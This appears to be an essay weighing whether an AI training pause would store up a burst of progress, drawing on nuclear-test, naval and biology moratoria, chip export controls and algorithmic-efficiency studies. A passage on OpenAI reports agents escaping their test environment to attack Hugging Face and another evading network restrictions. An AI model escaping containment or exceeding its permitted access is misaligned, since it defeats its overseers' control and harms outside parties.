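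Better data would not separate the effect of the treaties from the effect of the war. A navy's size depends mostly on how much of its income a country spends on ships, and the United States would have built a large fleet after Pearl Harbor with or without the earlier treaties. The main surge also began about five years after the limits ended. Navies did not have to store up improvements in aircraft, because they could fly each new model from the carriers they already had. The case shows how quickly a rich country can expand production in an emergency, which is relevant to the collapse of an AI treaty, but it gives little evidence that the naval treaties caused the surge.

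### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Nuclear testing is the best-documented case of rival powers stopping and restarting a military technology, though Heninger's survey does not cover it. In autumn 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports 45 Soviet explosions in the next 65 days.

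The yearly totals look as if tests were stored up during the pause and released afterwards, but four-year totals give a different impression. According to figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the three countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, 69 in 1961, 177 in 1962 and 47 in 1963.

| Years | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | All three | Average per year |
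|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58 | 145 | 65 | 18 | 228 | 57 |
| 1959–62 | 106 | 138 | 2 | 246 | 62 |
| 1963–66 | 178 | 41 | 3 | 222 | 56 |

Over four years that included almost three without tests, the three countries carried out slightly more tests than in the four years before. By this measure, they made up for nearly all the tests they had missed. But the 1962 total was far below the earlier trend. Testing had been growing by about 70 per cent a year since 1955, and at that rate there would have been roughly 950 tests in 1962. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how all three countries hurried to carry out tests before the moratorium, which inflated the 1958 total.

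The Soviet Union and the United States differed in how prepared they were to resume nuclear testing. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). The United States had let its test sites run down. According to Ogle, the army had 1,000 people at the Pacific proving ground on Eniwetok at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. American scientists resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but they needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. Two early attempts at high-altitude tests then failed because of missile and tracking problems, though such new and difficult experiments might have failed even without a moratorium.

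Expertise also faded. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, cited the moratorium and estimated that weapon designers' judgment deteriorates in perhaps three to five years without tests. They worked for a laboratory arguing for more tests, so they had an interest in this conclusion. A government working group, whose findings the State Department has published, expected the decline to depend partly on whether staff believed the suspension was permanent. If AI researchers behave the same way, a pause that everyone expects to end would preserve more skill, and therefore more of an overhang, than an equally long one that seemed permanent.

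Manufacturing capacity kept growing during the moratorium because it covered only tests. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* shows the American stockpile tripling from 7,345 warheads in 1958 to 22,229 in 1961. Factories were making production-ready designs, much as AI companies could keep running existing models during a ban on training. Production did not surge after the moratorium. The United States built more than 7,000 warheads a year in 1959 and 1960, but about 4,500 in 1962 and 3,200 in 1963. Later Department of Energy figures show the stockpile growing by only 10 per cent in 1963.

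### More tests, or better weapons?

The overhang argument requires a jump in what the technology can do, but a burst of tests shows only an increase in activity.

The largest American test, in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, and the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of October 1961 yielded 50 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *An unearthly spectacle*, 2021). This difference is weak evidence of a jump in technology, because designers can make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they like if they accept the extra weight (Wellerstein, *Kilotons per kilogram*, 2013). Tsar Bomba weighed 27 tonnes, and American officials judged that the Soviet designers had simply scaled up an ordinary design.

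Wellerstein prefers explosive power per kilogram as a rough measure of sophistication. The most efficient weapon in the American stockpile by that measure was the Mk-41 bomb, which went into production in 1960, during the moratorium and before the tests of 1962.

Smaller warheads give more support to the idea of a jump. Every American warhead that weighs less than a tonne and yields between 100 kilotons and a megaton dates from after 1962, and Wellerstein thinks the breakthroughs behind them probably first appeared in that year's tests. In 1961 American officials believed they could build a 100-megaton bomb that yielded 7.35 kilotons per kilogram. After the 1962 tests, they thought 11 kilotons per kilogram might be possible for a 50-megaton bomb. Nobody built either bomb, and Wellerstein doesn't give a year-by-year trend that would show whether progress was faster than usual.

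It is also unclear how much of the gain the designers had stored up. They could calculate during the moratorium, and some important work needed no full-scale tests. But Kennedy said that scientists had analysed and re-analysed the 1958 data and that "it can tell us no more without new data". He was justifying new tests, so he may have exaggerated. If he was roughly right, the stock of useful ideas had nearly stopped growing by the third year, and a longer moratorium would not have produced a proportionally larger jump. The results also took time to use. Kennedy expected Soviet laboratories to spend two or three years working through the data from their autumn tests.

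Those tests did concentrate on important weapons. In two months, the Soviet Union carried out 14 tests with yields of about a megaton or more, almost as many as the 16 in all the years before the moratorium. Its military position did not make a comparable leap. Kennedy said the tests had brought substantial gains but not superiority.

Unrestricted testing also lasted less than two years. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they are more expensive. Nobody can say what would have happened if unrestricted testing had continued.

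### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar guidelines replaced it. Scientists had first joined DNA this way in 1972, so any trend from before the moratorium would rest on only two years of progress.

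Progress was fast after the moratorium. Researchers used bacteria to make a human hormone in 1977 and human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. But work that the moratorium did not cover had continued, and the young field was already attracting money and people. Two much better methods of reading DNA appeared in 1977, after the pause, so they cannot have been stored up during it. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered only part of a new field, so it could hardly have stored up much progress.

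The second, longer pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. This halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten of them. Meanwhile, reading and synthesising genes became cheaper, largely because of demand from other kinds of biology. These were good conditions for an overhang, since the main tools improved whether or not anyone did the restricted experiments.

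The government lifted the pause in December 2017 but required a special review of the most dangerous proposals. Only three projects had gone through that review by 2022. That number can't be fairly compared with the earlier 21 because the new rules defined the category differently, and a count of projects is a poor measure of what virologists could do. Still, there was no visible rush to restart. In May 2025, a presidential order again paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

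### How much the missing examples count

Most of the several hundred graphs show technologies that nobody interrupted. Only outside interruptions that later ended can test the overhang argument, and Heninger may have had very few of these. Suppose that full catch-up follows 30 per cent of such interruptions. A search that covered 20 of them would then find no case of it less than once in a thousand times, so finding none would be strong evidence that full catch-up is less common than that. If the search covered only five, it would find none about one time in six.

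The search was also designed to find complete recoveries. In the invented two-year pause, where the catch-up fraction is one half, developers make two years of ordinary progress in the first year after the ban and then continue at their usual speed, one year behind. On a graph with one point per year, this would appear as a single steep step that stops short of the old trend line, and few people would notice it in noisy data. Yet even a partial recovery of this size could make a pause harmful if the later months are valuable enough. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence against a full return to trend than against a partial one.

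Whether the nuclear tests show an overhang also depends on the baseline. Testing in 1962 was somewhat above normal if the baseline is the 1958 total, far above it if the baseline is the average of the previous four years, and far below it if the baseline assumes that the growth between 1955 and 1958 would have continued. Someone who chooses the baseline after seeing the data can therefore find an overhang or dismiss one.

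The additional cases are also a biased sample. People remember the naval treaties because a world war followed, and the nuclear test moratorium because it ended with the largest man-made explosion in history, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often a burst follows a pause.

Heninger's explanations for the lack of examples also have different implications for AI. If overhangs are rare because temporary bans seldom end completely, there is little historical evidence about what happens when one does. If they are rare because investors and skilled people leave, or because a ban reduces demand for the inputs, then an AI pause should lead to a smaller jump even if it ends on schedule. The decline of the American test sites supports the second explanation, while the secret Soviet preparations show that a government can avoid such a decline if it plans to resume. If computing power is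 the main bottleneck in AI, as AI Impacts suggests it might be, the survey is a less reliable guide to AI than to most fields.

Heninger still thinks an overhang is plausible enough to worry about, but he objects to treating it as the most likely result of a pause. He expects progress to resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumes at all. His evidence supports the objection better than the forecast, because few relevant restrictions have ended.

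One of his readers suggested getting a larger sample from technologies that depend on an input whose patents have expired. A patent restricts what competitors may do while other research continues, and the restriction ends completely on a date known years ahead. Researchers could choose the cases by expiry date before looking at what happened next, which would avoid picking only the famous ones. But patent holders can keep improving their own products, so even these cases would be closer to a pause by some companies than to a general halt.

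## What AI's own record shows

Some of the conditions the overhang argument describes have already occurred in parts of the AI field. Before 2012, hardly anyone used the world's large stock of graphics chips for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Since 2022, the United States has limited Chinese developers' supply of chips. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training.

### Graphics chips in 2012

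In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs could make five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. Their network failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. Training took five or six days on two ordinary gaming chips. People often cite this as a case of researchers suddenly exploiting hardware that already existed.

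The stock of hardware was real, because gamers owned millions of graphics chips and Nvidia had offered software since 2007 that let programmers use them for other calculations. But several groups had trained neural networks on graphics chips before 2012, and one had won smaller image contests that way. A network as large as Toronto's also needed a collection of labelled photographs the size of ImageNet to learn from, and ImageNet dates only from 2009. Most specialists in computer vision also doubted that neural networks were worth the effort. The case therefore resembles Bostrom's original overhang, in which the hardware is ready before the other things AI needs.

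The best error rate in the contest fell by about two percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by about ten in 2012. It kept falling, to about 12 per cent in 2013 and 7 per cent in 2014. The overhang argument predicts that after a ban, progress will speed up briefly and then return to its ordinary pace. In the contest, the faster pace lasted, partly because companies began paying for much larger training runs.

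The case is good evidence that useful hardware can sit idle and that a small team can put it to use quickly once the other ingredients exist. It cannot show how much lost progress developers would recover after a ban, because nothing had interrupted progress in this case.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese researchers can still improve their methods. If they have accumulated methods that they lack the chips to apply, a larger supply of chips should bring a burst of progress.

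Chinese developers are severely short of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The gap in the size of the largest training runs has grown somewhat, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap in total computing budgets has not changed much, and that this explains the steady lag.

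The lag is also about as long as the chip shortage alone would produce. In October 2026, Parrack estimated that a leading American company had about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year, as the estimates given earlier suggest, that advantage equals four to six months of growth. The actual lead is a few months. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Chinese developers have a large stock of unused, superior methods. They had little reason to build one up, since they never stopped training and could use most improvements as soon as they found them.

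DeepSeek's R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months, using perhaps a tenth of the training computation, although the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 is the example that most resembles a stored jump, but the chip supply had not eased beforehand. DeepSeek had efficient methods of its own, and OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible.

Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computation needed for a given level of capability several-fold. After a general pause, the leading developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy, so the speed at which followers catch up is weak evidence of how fast the leaders could reach where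 they would have been without the pause.

The best test of stored methods would be a period in which the chip supply grew suddenly. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Neither relaxation is a good test, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison came too soon after the H200 decision for developers to have installed many new chips and finished training on them. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of either change on Chinese models. Smuggling and rented foreign data centres make the effect harder to isolate, because they supplied some chips even when the rules were strict.

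Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. A wider gap would be unsurprising while American companies build data centres much faster than Chinese companies can. It would not be evidence against a stored jump, because the restriction is still in force.

### Interruptions at OpenAI

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company paused training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). The pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for the models OpenAI was preparing to release (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). On 18 August the largest planned run of this kind was still on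 hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026).

On 20 September another agent got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

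Someone who expects overhangs could point out that OpenAI stopped twice, abandoned a model and still had one of the two best models by November. Parrack, however, concluded in late October that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release had set the company back by weeks to months. Neither reading has much support, because outsiders do not know when OpenAI would otherwise have released a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

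The interruptions were also too short for their effects to be measured. If effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year, two weeks of progress adds 11 to 16 per cent. Estimates of the computation used for any one model are uncertain by far more than that, and companies release major models weeks or months apart. Release dates would therefore look much the same whether OpenAI lost two weeks for good or recovered them completely.

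Even a longer stop at one company would be a poor guide to a general pause, because its rivals would keep working. The company could learn from their new models what was possible, chip makers would keep expanding to supply the rivals, and investors and staff would expect the company to resume soon. All of this favours a quick recovery. But the company would lose customers to its rivals while it was stopped. OpenAI also spent the time rebuilding its security, and stricter controls may have slowed its research afterwards. A slow recovery could therefore come from the new controls even if the company had plenty of unused chips and ideas.

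Shelving a finished model is even weaker evidence. It keeps the model from customers, but researchers can start on the next one immediately, using what they learned from the last. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived weeks later, as one would expect if development had hardly stopped.

### Whether ideas can pile up without computing power

Researchers would still have ideas during a ban on larger training runs, but how useful those ideas would be depends on what has been driving algorithmic progress.

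Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. Epoch AI collected four from 2024 and 2025, which put the yearly gain at 3, 3, 6 and 20 times. The range around each one starts at 2 or less and ends at 40 or more. Researchers usually make these estimates by comparing how much computation different models needed to reach similar test scores. Developers seldom publish those computation figures, and many estimates assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. One critic found that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate in one of the studies as much as nine times slower.

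All these estimates come from years in which developers kept increasing the size of training runs, and that growth may account for much of the progress. In the experiment that compared the transformer with an older design, the transformer's advantage grew as the runs got larger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who ran it, extended the trend to runs of 10²³ calculations and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000 times. That is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the total is very uncertain. Most of the estimated gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The many other improvements they examined added little. If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using two inventions at ever larger scale.

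A cap on training runs would stop this kind of progress at once, but the gain would arrive with the larger runs when the cap ended. In the experiment, using 30 times the computation made the transformer's advantage over the older design about four times larger. The older design would therefore need about 124 times as much computation to match the larger transformer run as to match the smaller one. So methods already known before a pause could add to the jump after it, even if researchers discovered nothing in the meantime.

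Better data may be the other large source of progress. Developers now filter web text heavily, have models write training material, and build tasks for models to practise on. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation for recent gains than scale, because models improved over a year in which training runs grew little. Companies could keep improving their data during a pause, and they could use much of it immediately even under a limit on the size of training runs.

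Some techniques are useful only in large models. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason before it answers would have done little for GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model of 2019, but became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models matched other models' scores with roughly a tenth of the computation. OpenAI released the first one in 2024, and several other companies released their own within months. Researchers could make another discovery like this during a pause if today's models are large enough for it. If it needs larger models, they would have to wait for those, but might then use it quickly.

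Most research computing goes into work that comes before the final training run. According to Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, this work includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A law that stopped only the largest runs would leave most of this work legal, and new methods would accumulate. A cap on all research computing would also slow the search for new methods.

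### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's recent progress complicates these estimates, because AI now does part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

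The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The tests are becoming too easy for the newest models, and success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

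METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is a credible judge and had no payment from Anthropic at stake, but readers have to take part of its conclusion on trust because they can't see that evidence.

Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step up in progress at Claude Mythos, which the company announced in April 2026, and its old pace otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the company's internal models don't fit this account. Outsiders who saw only public models could also misjudge the pace of research after a pause. If a company released several months of internal work at once, the public would see a jump even if its research had resumed at the ordinary speed.

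METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting this extra computing separately reduces AI's share to less than half. Companies can also afford more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

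Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, so the calculation first finds how much faster they must improve. In an invented example, computing power and methods each triple effective compute every year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the logarithmic growth rate raises the yearly gain to 81-fold. If computing power still contributes only a threefold gain, methods must contribute a 27-fold gain, which is three times their old logarithmic rate. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

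Second, researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of progress in methods grows only with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. Both figures are uncertain, and Tadepalli's point about extra computing would lower Cotra's.

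### Does the feedback make stored chips matter less?

Some supporters of a pause reply to Leicht that a compute overhang hardly matters, because removing humans from AI research will speed up progress far more. This is plausible. Developers end the hypothetical two-year pause with four times as many chips. Quadrupling research computing makes human researchers about 1.9 times as productive, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. Cotra estimates that AI may already have sped up Anthropic's progress in methods by more than that. This speedup could compound as each model helps to build the next.

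But the two effects multiply each other. Once AI systems do most of the research, extra chips supply labour as well as experiments, so research could go almost four times as fast instead of 1.9 times as fast. Parrack argues the same about rival countries, saying that as AI improves, a lead in computing power increasingly becomes a lead in research speed. A stock of chips that would help human researchers modestly could therefore help automated researchers a great deal.

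The disagreement depends partly on whether a shortage of computing power would otherwise limit the feedback. In economic models of the feedback, automated research can keep accelerating by itself if doubling all the research done so far would more than double the efficiency of AI software. If not, the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Epoch AI thinks they make a runaway acceleration look too likely because they ignore how much software progress has come from larger training runs, although they also start from a rate of software progress that is probably too low. On balance, Epoch AI leans towards the view that computing power is a strong bottleneck.

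*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, by contrast, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted details of the possible bottlenecks. If METR is right, AI research will soon be very fast with or without a stock of chips, and supporters of a pause are right to worry more about the feedback. If Epoch AI is right, scarce computing power is one of the things slowing the feedback, and a pause that let chips accumulate would weaken that protection.

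The acceleration would also lower the catch-up fraction, because a pause forgoes more progress when AI normally advances faster. If AI doubled the normal rate in the invented example, the same ninefold stock would recover only a quarter of the missed progress instead of half. Existing models could keep helping researchers during a ban on stronger ones, so the stock of methods would probably grow faster too. But with the same fourfold growth in chips, developers would still recover half only if methods improved 4.5-fold in each year of the pause instead of 1.5-fold.

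## Observations that would separate accumulation from memoryless progress

Tectonic plates load a fault at nearly the same rate whatever the fault does, whereas investors and chip makers would respond to an AI ban. Growth in chip supply is uneven even without a ban. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of how much has built up, and a test of the overhang argument has to measure the buildup directly. If no burst followed a five-year pause, the reason might be that chip makers had stopped expanding and little had built up.

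Accumulation is easier to measure in chips than in rock. The geophysicist Yuri Fialko notes that hardly anyone has measured stress directly at the depths where earthquakes start, and proposes estimating it from the angles between certain pairs of faults. Analysts can estimate chip numbers from sales, company accounts and electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Estimates of growth can be more accurate than estimates of the total, because an error repeated every year cancels out.

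Chips also lose value during a pause. For five recent AI chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Many chips delivered in the first year of a five-year ban would be past that age when the ban ended. They would still work, and after years of growth they would be a small share of the total stock. Even so, a stock of chips is less durable than strain in a locked fault.

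Faults rupture repeatedly, but a general pause might happen only once, and people would choose when to end it. A government might end a pause early because its industry was visibly ready to resume, or leave one in place for years because hardly anyone was pressing to restart. Longer pauses would then seem to store less than they did. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training might end, including an expiry date, a change of mind and a court ruling. A court ruling would probably make the fairest test, because judges would decide for legal reasons, on a date that had little to do with the number of waiting chips and that developers could not easily plan around.

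### How many pauses a test of timing would need

Seismologists partly make up for the slowness of faults by pooling data from many of them. Rong and colleagues used the whole Pacific rim to test the seismic cycle because large earthquakes are too rare in California alone. There is no such collection of general AI pauses, and a short calculation shows how many it would need.

Suppose we want to know whether pauses collapse at random or tend to last about the same time. If they collapse at random, their durations follow an exponential distribution. For the alternative, take a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4, which has a standard deviation of half its mean. (The gamma is one of five renewal models that *Updating seismic hazard at Parkfield* compares.) Assume that both distributions have the same known mean, and measure each duration *t* as a multiple of it. The exponential density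 is e^(−*t*) and the gamma density is (4⁴/6) *t*³ e^(−4*t*), so each observed duration adds

log(4⁴/6) + 3 log *t* − 3*t*

to the log-likelihood in favour of the gamma model.

If the gamma model is right, each duration adds 0.36 on average to the log likelihood ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of log 20, or about 3.0, which takes about eight durations. A 90% chance of reaching that total requires about 16. Even if every duration equalled the mean, it would take four. If pauses collapse at random instead, about three durations are usually enough for 20 to 1 evidence the other way, because some are likely to be very short, which is almost impossible under the gamma model.

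The six intervals between Parkfield's earthquakes from 1857 to 2004 average 24.5 years. With that mean, they favour the gamma model by about 29 to 1. But they took 147 years to collect, at a place seismologists had singled out because its earthquakes looked regular. A similar record of AI pauses would come too late to inform a decision about the first pause.

A single pause could provide much more evidence about the size of a jump than about its timing, because the accumulation and memoryless accounts can predict growth rates that differ by a factor of nine.

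### What each account predicts

In the invented example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and each year of a pause stores a threefold gain. The table assumes that developers use all the stored gains in the first year after the pause.

| Account | First-year growth after a one-year pause | After a two-year pause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 27-fold | 81-fold | Growth is no faster after a long pause with a large measured stock than after a short one with a small stock |
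| Memoryless progress | 9-fold | 9-fold | Growth is well above ninefold, then falls back |
| Lost talent and capital | Below 9-fold | Lower still | Growth is ninefold or more from the start |
| Clustering | Irregular | Irregular, with no link to length | Bursts come no closer together than chance would produce |

Accumulation also implies that the burst ends when the stock runs out. This helps distinguish the burst from growth caused by AI speeding up AI research, which would stay fast or keep rising. For the same reason, the baseline in the memoryless row should be the rate people expected for that year without a pause, including any acceleration already under way. If that rate had doubled since the pause began, comparing progress with the old rate would make the acceleration look like a stored jump.

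Even if growth returned to the expected rate, the pause might have stored something, because extra chips could speed developers up by just enough to offset the loss of staff and investors. Detecting this would require separate records of chips, research staff and spending. If stored jumps followed the laboratory pattern that Beeler and colleagues found, growth after two years would exceed growth after one year by less than the table shows.

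In the clustering account, an impressive first model attracts money and people, which makes another leap more likely soon afterwards. The first burst of progress could look like accumulation, but the total gain would not be limited by the stock auditors had measured beforehand. A series of leaps far beyond that stock would therefore favour clustering.

### Old methods on new chips, and new methods on old ones

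Researchers can carry out a real version of AI Impacts' thought experiment about a GPT-4-sized training run in 2018 by training models with old and new recipes, using small and large amounts of computation.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran such a test on programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. They ran old and new programs on computers from 1999 and 2019, giving each program 200 problems and up to 15 minutes for each problem.

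| Program | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New programs on the old computer did slightly better than old programs on the new one. But the comparison across each row matters more for a pause. Twenty years of better hardware let Grasp solve only three more problems, while each of the newer programs gained more than 80. Accumulated hardware may therefore be worth little until methods exist that can use it. Fichte and colleagues had to choose problems that the old programs and the old computer could handle, so the exact numbers might be quite different on another set.

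In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of language-model recipes and training text from 2019 to 2025. In their largest runs, of 10¹⁹ calculations, better text helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent. If that held for larger models, developers could use much of the progress in data during a pause, without waiting for bigger runs. But frontier runs are much larger, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less there, while many recipe improvements matter more because they make large runs possible at all. They also trained only one model for each combination in their main grid.

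A similar experiment could estimate what a pause would store. Researchers would take the best methods from the start and end of a chosen period and train a model with each, using the amount of computation typical of each date, for four models in total. They would then divide the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, into three parts: what new chips add to old methods, what new methods add on old chips, and what appears only when the two are combined. If new chips with old methods produced more than half of the gain, a stock of chips alone could cause a burst. If more than half appeared only in combination, holding back either input would prevent most of the jump. If new methods on old chips produced a large gain, much of the progress would still happen gradually under a limit on the size of training runs.

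The combined part could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* times the quality of the algorithms *A*, but only while *T* is greater than *A*. Once algorithms catch up, capability stays at *T*² until compute grows again. If a pause held *T* fixed at that point while researchers made *A* four times as good, nobody would see any improvement. Quadrupling *T* when the pause ended would then raise capability 16-fold. The paper also suggests that researchers facing a long compute shortage might instead develop methods for small runs, as many academics do now, so a pause could change which ideas accumulate as well as how many.

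The choice of baseline can decide the result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) considered a series of ever larger modern language models. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to the older design that transformers replaced, but does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer, over which their advantage stays at a factor of two. Adding up separate improvements is also unreliable. Judging by their individual effects, the changes tested should have made training 21.7 times as efficient, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. The experiment therefore needs one reference method, chosen beforehand, and must compare complete training recipes instead of individual inventions. Researchers would also have to tune the old methods as carefully as the new ones, or they would exaggerate progress.

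How much research a pause would stop depends on which methods need large computers, and two studies have measured this differently. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that even a cap as low as the computation used for GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of a catalogue of past innovations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that work without much computation gave gains of up to 3.5 times, while the most valuable methods depended on scale. Both can be right, since Barnett counts innovations while the other study measures their gains, which matter more for predicting a jump.

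### Developers who waited for different lengths of time

Industry-wide records can't show whether methods improve because time passes or because developers have more computing power, since computing power has risen steadily over time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute drives progress in methods. They conclude that the length of the tasks AI can complete must grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in chip supply would also slow progress in methods. A model in which ideas simply arrive with time could fit the same records. The two models would predict different progress in methods during a pause, or among developers whose chip supplies grew at different rates.

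Such a comparison has to allow for differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates a model's performance into the effects of training compute, progress shared by everyone, the company's own methods and the individual model. In one version of the analysis, the effect of the individual model was so large that models near the top of the range used computation 186 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. The first model a company releases after a restriction ends is therefore weak evidence, and several models from several companies would be much better.

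*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether improvements come from stored methods or new chips. It estimates the high scores that well-made models can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks those estimates against later models. The line between compute and scores held up well on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. Suppose Chinese developers suddenly received many more chips. If their next models landed on the existing line, the chips alone would explain the improvement. Scores well above the line on the stable tests, with the largest gains at the companies that had been short of chips for longest, would be evidence of stored methods.

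The gap between countries is a cruder measure. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months at different times, according to Epoch AI. If a delivery of chips were followed by a narrowing to five months, that would therefore mean little. It would be reasonable to ignore any change within the old range, and to check whether the extra chips were enough to explain a larger one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of capital as well as chips, which complicates the result. Copying from American models complicates it too. Even a company that could copy a rival's methods immediately would need to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, so an early comparison would miss part of any effect.

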